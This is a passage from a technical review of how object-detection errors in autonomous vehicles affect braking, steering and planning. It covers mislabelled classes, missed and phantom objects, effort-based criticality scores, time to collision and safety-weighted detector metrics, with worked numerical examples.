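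A label that alternates between car and truck usually doesn't affect the driving. Changing labels are dangerous when the tracker does not link detections of different classes. A cyclist whose label changes to pedestrian then starts a new track with no history, and this kind of lost history contributed to the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *ADPerf* (2025) describes a case where dropped frames, rather than changing labels, caused the loss. Objects that the tracker had stopped tracking came back as new ones without past positions, so the predictions for them were poor. The vehicle then replanned so often that it froze.

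Ivanovic and colleagues tried smoothing the labels over time with a majority vote over five frames, or half a second, but this corrected only 1–3% of the switches. Such a vote can remove a wrong label that lasts one or two frames, so nearly all the switches must have lasted longer. Some of them were probably not errors, since a change from "unknown" to "car" as an object comes closer means that the detector has recognised it.

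Voting over a longer period removes more errors. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) assigned each object the class it had held for most of its track, and got 47 of 48 right. But a vehicle has to act before the track is complete. If it votes over two seconds, a pedestrian first classified as a post can keep the wrong label for about a second after the detector starts classifying them correctly, and at 50 km/h the vehicle covers 14 m in that time. The one error in the lidar test was a cyclist who rode straight towards the sensor, so that her narrow outline resembled a pedestrian's. The sensor stood at the roadside, but a cyclist directly ahead of a vehicle, whose label matters most, presents the same narrow outline.

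### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Accuracy counts every wrong label equally. To account for which class was mistaken for which, testers can multiply a confusion matrix by a cost matrix, which assigns a penalty to each combination of true and reported class. In an example with invented numbers, detectors A and B each label 1,000 objects, and a penalty of 1 stands for one unnecessary slowdown.

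| Really there | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as cyclist | Reported as post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A: 200 pedestrians | 194 | 5 | 1 |
| Detector A: 100 cyclists | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| Detector A: 700 posts | 35 | 4 | 661 |
| Detector B: 200 pedestrians | 170 | 5 | 25 |
| Detector B: 100 cyclists | 4 | 86 | 10 |
| Detector B: 700 posts | 5 | 1 | 694 |
| Cost for each pedestrian | 0 | 2 | 500 |
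| Cost for each cyclist | 5 | 0 | 500 |
| Cost for each post | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both detectors label 950 objects correctly, so both have an accuracy of 95%. The expected cost per object is

E = (1/N) × Σ n(i, j) · c(i, j), summed over every true class i and reported class j,

where n is the count, c the cost and N the number of objects. For detector A the total is 10 + 500 + 20 + 500 + 39 = 1,069, or about 1.1 per object. For detector B it is 10 + 12,500 + 20 + 5,000 + 6 = 17,536, or about 17.5 per object. B is 16 times as costly because it tends to take people for posts, while A tends to take posts for people.

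The figure of 500 can't be measured from a dataset, because it compares an injury with a delay. The ranking in this example hardly depends on it. If c is the penalty for labelling a person as a post, A's total penalty is 69 + 2c and B's is 36 + 35c, so B is worse for any c above 1. The exact value matters more when a vehicle uses the matrix to decide how to treat an object. If the object could be a pedestrian or a post, treating it as a pedestrian has the lower expected penalty whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. A vehicle following this rule might slow down for most posts.

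The rule also needs probabilities that reflect the detector's actual uncertainty. Ivanovic and colleagues found that the detector behind the Lyft data gave nearly all the probability to its top-ranked class, even though that class sometimes changed. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a post with 100% probability, no cost matrix can correct the error.

### What the cost matrix leaves out

Assigning a single penalty to each confusion ignores distance and speed. Suppose a detector labels a pedestrian in the road as a post, the planner plots a path beside it, and the label becomes correct when the pedestrian is 10 m away. If the vehicle then brakes at 6 m/s² without any delay, it stops from 30 km/h in under 6 m, before reaching the pedestrian. From 50 km/h it needs 16 m, so it reaches the pedestrian at about 31 km/h. Testers could use separate matrices for different speeds and distances, but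 each matrix would then be based on fewer examples.

Rare confusions are hard to measure precisely, even with one matrix. Detector A mistook 1 of 200 pedestrians for a post. The 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%, and this uncertainty alone puts the total cost anywhere from roughly 580 to 3,300. The problem is worse for rare classes. In PUP, a dataset Ivanovic and colleagues collected in Tokyo, cars made up 81.9% of the objects, bicycles 0.8% and motorcycles 0.3%. The cells with the highest costs therefore often have the least data.

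Even when the label is right, predictors are worse at forecasting where rare classes of road user, such as cyclists, will go. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) added a fallback based on logical rules to predictors trained mostly on vehicles. Where the fallback was active, prediction errors fell most for buses, cyclists and pedestrians, and hardly changed on average for vehicles.

### Class hierarchies and control-aware training

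Researchers can avoid setting the severity of every confusion by hand if they arrange the classes in a tree. Pedestrian and cyclist might sit together under "vulnerable road user", with that group and vehicles under "road user", and posts on a separate branch for fixed objects. The severity of a mistake is then the number of levels one has to climb to reach a group that contains both classes. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist scores 1, for a car 2, and for a post 3.

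This is better than counting all mistakes alike, but the score is symmetric, so a post mistaken for a pedestrian also scores 3. The tree may also group classes by appearance when the planner groups them differently. The classifier behind PUP chose the right class 96.8% of the time, and Ivanovic and colleagues describe its mistakes as intuitive, such as confusing bicycles and motorcycles. That mistake would count as minor in a tree with a group for two-wheelers. But Autoware's avoidance module applies its crosswalk rule to bicycles and pedestrians, and its documentation doesn't list motorcycles under that rule.

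A tree of classes is more useful while the vehicle is driving. If a detector gives an object a 45% probability of being a pedestrian, 45% of being a cyclist and 10% of being a post, it can report "vulnerable road user" with 90% confidence. The planner can then apply the stricter of the two sets of rules. This only helps if the planner has rules for the broader group.

Another approach derives the weights from the planner. McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, did this for errors in predicted paths. They compute the planner's output u from the paths that everyone really took. Then they replace the path of one object n with a path that the predictor considers possible, and compute the output û again. They repeat this for several possible paths k and give the object the weight

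w(n) = max over k of |u − û(n, k)|.

The predictor then learns most from the objects that could have changed the driving. In a simulator, a car drove along a 200 m street while pedestrians walked on the pavement and occasionally crossed. The predictor led to 11 collisions in 100 runs with ordinary training and 1 with these weights, although the weights slightly increased its average position error, from 2.09 m to 2.14 m. Two other weightings from the same study led to 7 and 9 collisions. All the tests were on this kind of street.

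The same calculation could fill in a cost matrix for labels. Testers would keep an object's position and speed, change its class and run the planner again. The resulting weight would be specific to that scene, so it would account for distance and speed. However, it would measure only how much the plan changes. Braking needlessly for a post can weigh as much as failing to brake for a pedestrian, so testers would still have to add the direction of the change.

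### What experiments have measured

Few experiments isolate the effect of a wrong label on driving. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* reports the largest set of error-injection tests described so far, with 18,356 simulated drives through an intersection, 9,661 of which had inserted errors. The six types of error included missed objects, phantoms, shifted positions and delays, but not wrong labels.

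*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two predictors connected to the same planner, HAICU and the older Trajectron++, which accepts a single class for each object. With each predictor, the planner ran in closed loop on the nuPlan benchmark, where simulated traffic reacts to the ego vehicle, and planned eight seconds ahead. The overall driving score was 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.06. The average time to collision was 2.5 seconds with HAICU and 1.2 seconds with Trajectron++, though with wide margins of error.

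Shah and colleagues attribute the gain to HAICU's handling of class uncertainty. That is hard to accept, because nuPlan, as they acknowledge, supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU had no such uncertainty to handle during the test. They also write that the two predictors differ only in this respect, but Ivanovic and colleagues' 2021 description lists other differences, including that HAICU uses the same network components for every class. Ivanovic and colleagues credited these shared components when HAICU beat Trajectron++ on the Lyft data, where the class probabilities carried almost no information. In the nuPlan test, a baseline that ignores labels and assumes that everything keeps its current velocity scored 0.72, well above Trajectron++ and not clearly below HAICU. This suggests that depending heavily on a single label can do harm, but it doesn't measure the harm from wrong labels.

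The cleanest comparison is still from 2021, when Ivanovic and colleagues trained the trajectory predictor HAICU on the PUP dataset twice, once with the full class probabilities and once with only the most probable class. Over three seconds, the average position error was 0.65 m with the probabilities and 0.69 m without. That 4 cm difference would rarely matter for planning. But in one scene with a vehicle whose class was very uncertain, the full probabilities reduced the average error by 1.9 m and the error at the end of the prediction by 3.9 m.

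### Signs and signals

The planner needs the correct label for a traffic light or road sign because the label determines how the car should respond. If a detector reports a cyclist as a pedestrian, the planner can still use her correct position and speed to avoid her, but if it reports a red light as green, knowing the light's position doesn't help. The distance test from Oboril and colleagues can't detect this error because every distance is correct. Hoss and colleagues left signs and lights outside the main focus of their review of perception testing.

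The consequences again depend on the direction of the error. Reading a green light as red causes an unnecessary stop, while reading red as green can send the vehicle into crossing traffic. Reading an 80 km/h sign as 30 makes the vehicle slow down, while reading 30 as 80 can make it pass a school at 80 km/h. Reading "no parking" as "no stopping" changes nothing for a vehicle that is only passing through. A stored map can help catch some sign errors, but it can't show the current colour of a light.

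*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) proposes using a logic program to correct a neural network's labels for traffic lights and obstacles, based on the behaviour of nearby vehicles. For instance, if the network labels a light green but every car in the adjacent lanes has stopped at the line, the light is probably red. This evidence is missing on an empty road, and it can mislead when other drivers run a red light. It seems safer to let such a program change green to red than red to green.

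### Objects that fit no class

A standard classifier spreads a total probability of 1 over a fixed list of classes. If a horse walks onto the road and the list has no class for animals, the classifier will still give it a label, possibly with high confidence, and that label will be wrong however well the network has learned its classes. Autoware's clustering software supports ten classes, including "animal", "hazard" and "unknown", but the planner that contains its stopping software gained support for "animal" and "hazard" only in June 2026.

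With an "unknown" class, the detector doesn't have to pick a specific label, but the planner still has to decide how to respond. Autoware's stopping software has a separate sideways margin for unknown objects, and developers can also turn off stopping for them. The choice is hard because unknown objects can be very common. They made up 71.8% of the objects in the Lyft data but only 0.1% in PUP. A vehicle that braked for every unknown object near its path might hardly move if they were as common as in the Lyft data, while one that ignored them all could hit a fallen tree. A detector that reports occupied space without classifying it would at least give the planner an obstacle to stop for.

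One module may also handle a class that another does not. Autoware Foundation's *autoware simpl prediction* describes a predictor that publishes paths only for selected labels. If developers select only vehicles and pedestrians, the predictor publishes no path for a cyclist, even if the cyclist is labelled correctly.

*From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025) reports that detectors often misclassify people with strollers, luggage or umbrellas because they look like ordinary pedestrians. This error is harmless if the planner only uses the fact that a person is there, but it may be dangerous if the planner assumes a normal walking speed. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 7 m road in 5 seconds, while someone moving at 0.8 m/s takes almost 9.

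People who label training data have to make some arbitrary choices. In *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset recorded from bicycles and e-scooters, a rider waiting at a traffic light counts as a cyclist, while a person pushing a bicycle counts as two objects, a pedestrian and a bicycle. The only class for a bicycle without a rider is "stationary bicycle", so a bicycle that somebody is pushing across the road presumably gets that label. A planner that relied on the label would predict that the bicycle will stay where it is.

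## Missed objects and phantom objects: the consequence in braking and steering

A mislabelled cyclist is still in the world model, so the planner can avoid her. If the detector misses her, the vehicle keeps approaching without slowing down and needs a harder manoeuvre once the detector finds her. If the detector reports a phantom, an object that doesn't exist, the vehicle may immediately brake or swerve on a clear road, and the danger from braking depends mostly on who is following. The two errors need different measures because they endanger people in different ways.

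An error in distance or speed has the same effect as either a missed object or a phantom object, so Oboril and colleagues group a car that seems farther away or faster than it is with missed objects, and one that seems closer or slower with phantom objects.

### How a miss makes the braking harder

Suppose the ego vehicle is a distance R behind an object and closing on it at speed Δv, which is the ego vehicle's speed minus the object's. After the detector finds the object, a reaction time t passes before the brakes act, and the gap shrinks by Δv·t. Braking at a constant rate a then removes the closing speed in a time Δv/a. The average closing speed during the braking is Δv/2, so the gap shrinks by another Δv²/(2a). The vehicle just avoids a collision if this equals the distance that was left:

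Δv² / (2a) = R − Δv·t, and therefore a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)).

An ego vehicle driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a stationary car travels 3 m during a reaction time of 0.3 s. If the detector finds the car at 50 m, the vehicle has to brake at 10² / (2 × 47), or about 1.1 m/s², which is gentle. At 20 m it has to brake at 2.9 m/s², and at 10 m at 7.1 m/s², which is an emergency stop. Missing the car for the three seconds between 50 m and 20 m therefore adds 1.8 m/s² to the required braking, and missing it for one more second adds another 4.2 m/s². If the detector first finds the car less than 8 m away, the vehicle cannot stop in time even by braking at 10 m/s², about the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road.

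The required braking also rises steeply with speed. At 20 m/s, a stationary car first detected at 50 m already calls for 4.5 m/s².

Whether the vehicle can brake that hard depends on the road surface. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) reviews measures including the brake threat number, which is the required deceleration divided by the highest deceleration available. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the collision. For the car detected at 20 m, the number is about 0.4 on a dry road that allows 8 m/s² and about 1.5 on ice that allows 2 m/s².

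The braking delay can also last longer than the missed detection. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated highway drives in which the car ahead disappeared from the perceived scene for more than 0.4 s. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Emergency braking started 0.6 s late on average, enough time to travel 18 m at 30 m/s, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. Stop-and-go traffic produced fewer collisions, but the gap fell below 1 m in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the error.

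### Braking for nothing, with someone behind

If the planner treats a phantom object as a stationary car 20 m ahead, the formula gives the same deceleration as for a real car, 2.9 m/s². On an empty road, this braking delays the trip by a few seconds and makes the ride less comfortable. With traffic behind, it can cause a crash, which is one reason US regulators have investigated phantom braking.

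Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s, and a phantom makes the ego vehicle brake at 6 m/s² for two seconds, losing 12 m/s. The driver behind brakes equally hard but starts 1.3 s later, which is the reaction delay of the simulated drivers in *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022). The gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay, or 12 × 1.3 = 15.6 m. A driver following 12 m behind would hit the ego vehicle, but one 25 m behind would not.

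Cars further back may be in more danger than the first one. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains how the delays add up when each driver reacts only to the car directly in front. With a delay of 1.3 s each, the fourth driver starts braking 5.2 s after the ego vehicle. According to *Analyzing Rear-End Collision Risk Relevant to Autonomous Vehicles*, few studies have looked at human drivers hitting an autonomous vehicle from behind.

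The US rule on automatic emergency braking also treats the two errors differently. Under eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, which applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029, a vehicle approaching a test car or a pedestrian mannequin must not touch it. For false braking, testers drive at 80 km/h over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles, and the system must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the vehicle's deceleration. The rule doesn't limit how long this braking lasts, so a vehicle that braked at 2.4 m/s² for four seconds would lose 35 km/h and still pass. Neither procedure includes a following vehicle. But Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reports that carmakers, who want a looser rule, told the regulator that the no-contact requirement would cause more rear-end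 crashes.

Reducing one error often increases the other. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup emergency brake that waits for several consecutive scans to agree before it acts. In tests with crossing traffic, it braked in 1.1% of 71,497 harmless trials, but it failed to brake in 24% of the collisions that braking could have avoided. That failure rate may be acceptable for a backup, since the main system should have reacted earlier, but not for the main system.

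*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* directly compares the two errors in simulated drives through an intersection. Without inserted errors, about 1% of the drives ended in a collision. Missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2 (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 6.9), and phantoms multiplied them by 2.2 (1.5 to 3.2). However, the recorded traffic consisted of five cars on the crossing street, with none behind the ego vehicle. The factor for phantoms therefore excludes rear-end collisions, which are the greatest danger phantoms pose.

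### Scoring each error by effort

The group that proposed matching boxes at their nearest corners has since turned the braking formula into scores for individual errors. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard a vehicle would have to brake or steer because of each error, without running a planner. The method links the frames of an error into a track, so a car that the detector misses for ten seconds counts as one missed track.

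For a miss, they compute the required braking in every frame, allowing for the missed car's own acceleration or braking, and take the highest value as the Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR), capped at 10 m/s². For a stationary car, the calculation reduces to the formula above. Because they measure R to the object's centre, the score is somewhat too low at short range. If the centre of a 4.5 m car is 10 m away, its rear end is only 7.75 m away, and the required braking is 10.5 m/s² rather than 7.1.

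The False Speed Reduction (FSR) of a phantom is the average required braking, taken over the frames where braking is required, multiplied by the phantom's duration. In one nuScenes recording, a phantom stayed roughly 20 to 25 m ahead of a vehicle driving at about 8 m/s for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², so no single frame looks alarming, but the FSR reached 7.2 m/s, nearly the vehicle's whole speed.

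FSR is a score rather than a prediction of lost speed. The highest value in the study was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. Values can get this high partly because frames that require no braking still count towards the duration. A ten-second phantom that requires braking at 3 m/s² for only two seconds scores 30 m/s instead of 6 m/s. The calculation also uses the recorded speed in every frame, although a vehicle that had braked for the phantom would already be slower.

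FSR also doesn't measure the danger to the car behind. In one scene, Kaul and colleagues scored a phantom that called for braking at 1.46 m/s² over 12 seconds at a speed of 17.5 m/s, and another that called for 6.4 m/s² over 1.5 seconds at 9.5 m/s. If a vehicle really braked like this while the driver behind looked away for two seconds, the gap would shrink by about 3 m in the gentle case and 12 m in the hard one. The gentle case gets the higher score, even though it leaves the driver behind more time to react. Correcting this would require including the follower's distance and speed in the calculation, and nuScenes vehicles do record the traffic behind them.

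Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. Kaul and colleagues assume that both vehicles are 1.8 m wide and need 0.5 m between them, so their centres must be 2.3 m apart. A vehicle that accelerates sideways at a constant rate a for a time T moves by ½aT². If the object is straight ahead, the required acceleration is therefore

a = 2 × 2.3 / T²,

where T is the time until the collision minus the reaction time. For the stationary car in the earlier example, with the ego vehicle holding 10 m/s until it reaches the car, the two options compare as follows:

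| Distance at which the detector finds the car | Braking needed | Sideways acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.1 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 2.9 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| 10 m | 7.1 m/s² | 9.4 m/s² |

At 20 m, steering is gentler than braking, but at 10 m it requires more acceleration than braking does. It also exceeds 5 m/s², the cap Kaul and colleagues put on LEA because of the risk of rollover. In one nuScenes scene, a missed car in the ego lane had an MDR of 10 m/s² but an LEA of only about 0.5 m/s², and Kaul and colleagues conclude that a gentle lane change would have been enough. That is true only if the next lane was free, which LEA does not measure.

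### Fewer phantoms, more braking

Kaul and colleagues applied the scores to three detection pipelines on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar only, while BEVFusion combines lidar with cameras. A missed track counts as critical if its MDR is at least 4 m/s², and a phantom track if its FSR is at least 2.5 m/s. These are the results for cars on nuScenes:

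| Pipeline | Missed tracks | Critical misses | Phantom tracks | Critical phantoms | Total FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 | 4,723 |

AB3DMOT produced about 10% fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but their total FSR was 50% higher because they lasted longer or required harder braking. A tester who only counted phantoms would have preferred AB3DMOT. On Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT did better on both measures, with about half as many phantom cars as CenterPoint and less than half the total FSR.

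BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms and the most misses on nuScenes. Some of this may come from the confidence cut-off, which was 0.1 for all three pipelines. Since the detectors assign confidence differently, the same cut-off can discard many detections from one and few from another. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that any of the pipelines is better at every setting.

Across both datasets, the researchers report that 65% to 93% of errors fell below the criticality thresholds. Between 70% and 84% of missed tracks and between 76% and 93% of phantom tracks were in the lowest of four severity zones, whose upper limit is an MDR of 2 m/s² or an FSR of 1 m/s. This supports the view that most perception errors have little effect on driving, but the exact shares depend heavily on how the researchers decided which objects could be in the way.

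### Objects that were never in the way

The braking formula uses only the distance along the ego vehicle's heading, so it can give a high score to an object on the far side of the road. Kaul and colleagues therefore score only objects that pass a reachability gate, a test of whether a collision is physically possible within five seconds. The gate represents each vehicle as an ellipse around its predicted position. The ellipse grows over time to cover the places the vehicle could reach by speeding up, braking or steering.

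Each car's ellipse grows quickly. With the chosen limit of 2 m/s² for sideways acceleration, its half-width after τ seconds is 0.9 + τ² metres. After three seconds, the ellipses of two cars driving side by side overlap even if the cars are 19 m apart. The gate does not account for lanes, kerbs or traffic rules, so it also admits oncoming cars that are passing in their own lane.

Kaul and colleagues found that about 90% of the critical missed-car tracks on nuScenes stayed at least 1.75 m to the side of the ego path, and half of these were more than 20 m to the side. Roughly 240 of the 2,379 critical missed-car tracks in the table therefore came within 1.75 m.

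Kaul and colleagues also tried a tighter gate, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether the two outlines overlap. It kept 2% of missed tracks and 1% of phantom tracks, compared with 98% and 93% for the loose gate. The number of critical misses, with trucks included, fell from 2,946 to 47. But the tighter gate can discard real dangers, such as an oncoming car that is predicted to go straight but is about to turn across the ego vehicle's path. A gate that used a lane map would probably be better than either, and they suggest adding one.

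### Time to collision

The most widely used measure of how critical a situation is doesn't involve braking at all. Time to collision (TTC), which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972, is the time until two road users collide if they carry on as they are. For a vehicle approaching an object straight ahead, it is R/Δv. Substituting this into the braking formula gives

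a = Δv / (2(TTC − t)).

Two misses with the same TTC can therefore call for very different braking, depending on the closing speed.

The two measures can rank misses in opposite orders. Suppose the ego vehicle is closing at 5 m/s on a missed car 9 m ahead. Kaul and colleagues list the TTC of 1.8 s as critical but the required braking of 1.7 m/s² as safe. If the ego vehicle is closing at 30 m/s on a missed car 120 m ahead, the TTC is 4 s (safe) but the required braking is 4.1 m/s² (critical).

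The slow approach is more urgent in one sense, because with braking at 8 m/s² the detector has another 1.2 s to find the car before a collision becomes unavoidable, compared with 1.8 s in the fast approach. This remaining time is essentially what engineers call time to brake. But a collision in the fast approach would be far worse. Westhofen and colleagues quote a formula by Joksch that estimates the probability of a fatality as (δ/31.74)⁴, where δ is the change in a car's speed during the impact, in m/s. If neither car brakes and both have the same mass, δ is half the closing speed. The estimate is then about 5% for the fast approach and 1 in 26,000 for the slow one. In this example, required deceleration is therefore a better guide than TTC to the harm a collision would cause, though TTC better indicates how soon the detector has to recover.

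Such disagreements were common in Kaul and colleagues' data. Of 3,237 missed tracks with an MDR above 3 m/s², 42% never had a TTC below 2 s, so a 2 s TTC filter would have skipped them. Some of them were probably objects far off the path. The rank correlation between MDR and a simpler required-deceleration measure that assumes constant speeds was 0.30 with the loose gate but 0.68 with the tighter one, so the two measures differ less than the loose-gate result suggests.

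TTC also has a weakness at intersections. Westhofen and colleagues point out that a model that treats road users as points predicts a collision only when two of them reach the same spot at the same instant. Such a model gives an infinite TTC for a cyclist who will cross 0.2 s ahead of the vehicle. Modeling road users at their real sizes helps, but Westhofen and colleagues recommend combining several measures in cities.

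Measures used to trigger emergency braking can miss collisions at low speeds. The backup brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* relies on time to brake and the brake threat number. It missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a car ahead, all of them slow approaches to a stopped car in which both measures stayed below their thresholds until contact. The brake threat number can stay low because, by its formula, a vehicle moving at 1 m/s needs to brake at only 0.7 m/s² for a stopped car 1 m away. A bump at that speed rarely hurts anyone in a car, but it could injure a person standing behind a reversing vehicle.

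### Screening, but not certification

Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to pick out errors for engineers to examine, and write that no single score establishes that an event is safety-critical. A high score for a harmless error matters little in this screening, because an engineer can look at the recording, see that the missed car was on the other side of the road, and move on. To certify a detector, a tester would also need to know that the low-scoring errors are harmless, which the scores can't show.

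The main difficulty is that the detector was not driving the recorded vehicle. In an Argoverse 2 recording, BEVFusion failed to detect a car in the ego lane for about 16 seconds. This potentially fatal miss received a moderate MDR of 2.4 m/s², well below the critical threshold, partly because the recorded vehicle slowed down and stopped behind the car. A vehicle that relied on BEVFusion alone would have had no reason to slow down, and the required braking would have kept rising.

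The scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the gate. Kaul and colleagues point out that a car whose reported box falls just outside the 2 m matching limit may receive a high MDR, although a planner could still brake for the box. The box may then receive an FSR as a phantom.

A vehicle can't use the scores as a warning on the road either, because computing them requires annotations of what was really there. To find out whether the 16-second miss would have ended in a crash, testers would have to rerun the scene in closed loop, with BEVFusion's output controlling the brakes.

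## Scoring detectors by the errors that affect driving

Effort scores pick out individual errors, but a team choosing between two detectors also needs an overall score for each. In the usual one, mAP, a car missed in the ego lane counts the same as a car missed in a car park. To fix this, some researchers weight each object by its position and motion. Others feed the detector's output to a planner and measure how much the planning changes. These scores are useful only if they predict how the vehicle will drive, and few of the researchers who proposed them checked this.

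In a hypothetical scene, the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s. One car is stopped in its lane 20 m ahead, and another is parked 20 m ahead and 15 m to the right, well away from the road. If the detector misses just one of the cars, its recall is 50% whichever one it misses, but only missing the car in the lane matters for driving.

### Weights based on distance and motion

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give every object a criticality between 0 and 1. They assume that the ego vehicle and the object both keep their current velocity, and work out three quantities: the distance now, the distance at the moment when the two are closest, and the time until that moment. The same formula turns each quantity x into a score:

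κ = max(0, 1 − x²/Z²),

where Z is a limit that the tester chooses. The score is 1 when x is zero and drops to 0 at the limit. The scores for distance (κ_d), closest distance (κ_r) and time (κ_t) then combine into one weight:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t).

One high score is enough to make the weight high. Ceccarelli and Montecchi use the weights in place of simple counts. With κ computed from the true position and speed, and κ′ from the reported ones, their safety-weighted recall and reliability-weighted precision are

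R = Σ κ′(found) / [Σ κ(found) + Σ κ(missed)],

P = Σ κ(found) / [Σ κ′(found) + Σ κ′(phantoms)],

both capped at 1. Sweeping the confidence cut-off gives a critical average precision, just as it gives ordinary AP. Mixing κ and κ′ has an odd side effect. If two cars have weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and the detector misses the second but reports the first too close, with a weight of 0.9, its weighted recall is a perfect 1.

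Ceccarelli and Montecchi use limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 s in one of their illustrations. With those limits, the car in the lane in the invented scene has a weight of 1 because its closest distance is zero. The parked car scores 0.31 for distance, 0.44 for closest distance and 0.94 for time, which gives it a weight of 0.98. Weighted recall is therefore 49% if the detector misses the car in the lane and 51% if it misses the parked one, so the weighting barely distinguishes the two errors.

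The time score causes the problem because it depends on how soon the object will be at its closest, but not on how close it will be. Under these formulas, even a car parked 40 m from the road gets a weight of almost 1 just before the ego vehicle draws level with it, because the weight must be 1 whenever any of the three scores is 1. Multiplying the time score by the closest-distance score before combining them would probably work better.

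The weights can also be too low for an object that could soon become a hazard. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car with a gap of 25 m, both at exactly 20 m/s. Ceccarelli and Montecchi then set the closest-distance and time scores to zero, which leaves a weight of 0.31. But the safe distance is about 29 m with the RSS values used earlier, so the gap is already too short if the car ahead brakes a second later. If the ego vehicle is slightly faster than the car ahead, the weight jumps to 1.

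Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors on the cars in the nuScenes validation scenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The ranking differed from the ordinary AP ranking in 567 of the combinations when a match required centres within 0.5 m, and in 1,425 when it required them within 4 m. They conclude that the choice of detector may depend on whether testers count all objects or only the relevant ones. But the detectors that changed places were often nearly equal. At 0.5 m, the best detector by AP scored 0.722 and the next scored 0.717. In one of the combinations that changed the ranking most, the first detector scored 0.7895 and the second 0.7903.

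Testers also choose the limits. With limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 s, which gave two of the detectors their highest scores, the parked car in the invented scene has a weight of 0. One second later, when the ego vehicle is 10 m closer, its weight is 0.87. Ceccarelli and Montecchi advise testers to derive the limits from the intended use. This is sensible, but testers should do it before they see the rankings, or they could pick limits that favour their own detector.

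### Safe distances and perception zones

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) uses the RSS safe distances to decide which objects are relevant. The method predicts where all road users will be over the next 1.1 braking times. An undetected object is safety-critical if it comes closer than the safe distance in that period. In the invented scene, braking at 5 m/s² takes 2 s, so the prediction covers 2.2 s. The car in the lane is 20 m away, and the safe distance to it is about 17 m. The ego vehicle will be closer than that in 0.3 s, so the miss counts. The parked car is too far to the side to count, so this test separates the two cars correctly.

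The full score is

S = w_D·S_D + w_T·S_T,

where the weights w_D and w_T add up to 1. S_D, the detection part, starts as the mean of two quantities: 1 minus the number of misses and phantoms per real object, and the average IoU of the matched boxes. S_T does the same job for tracking. Volk and colleagues reduce both parts if the detector finds relevant objects late, and again for the worst safety-critical miss in each frame. They multiply by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it could cause minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

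In a frame from KITTI, the example detector found five of nine objects and reported no false positives, so its recall was 56% and its precision 100%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the ego vehicle could have killed, so the safety score was 0. The safety score describes the frame better than recall or precision does, but the factors that reduce it for dangerous misses are still arbitrary. A detector with a basic score of 0.8 and a miss that risks serious injury gets 0.4, the same as a mediocre detector with no dangerous misses.

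The safety score can rank detectors differently from mAP. On KITTI recordings, the image detector Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). The safety score also depends heavily on the scene. On a simulated country road, a third detector, RRC, found only 14% of the objects but scored 0.79, which is "very good" on Volk and colleagues' scale. There were only two objects, and the one that RRC hardly ever found was too far away to matter. The score is reasonable for that drive, but it is weak evidence of how RRC would do on another.

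Using RSS to decide which objects are relevant requires assumptions about how other drivers will behave. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, object that these assumptions can exclude a vehicle that could hit the ego vehicle. For example, two cars side by side won't collide if both brake in a straight line, but they may if one of them swerves. They want a perception zone to be complete, meaning that it contains every safety-critical object. They would also like it to be sound, meaning that it contains nothing else, but they are willing to give that up because an unsound zone only makes the requirements on the detector stricter than necessary.

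Their zone is the set of all situations from which a collision is possible within a chosen time:

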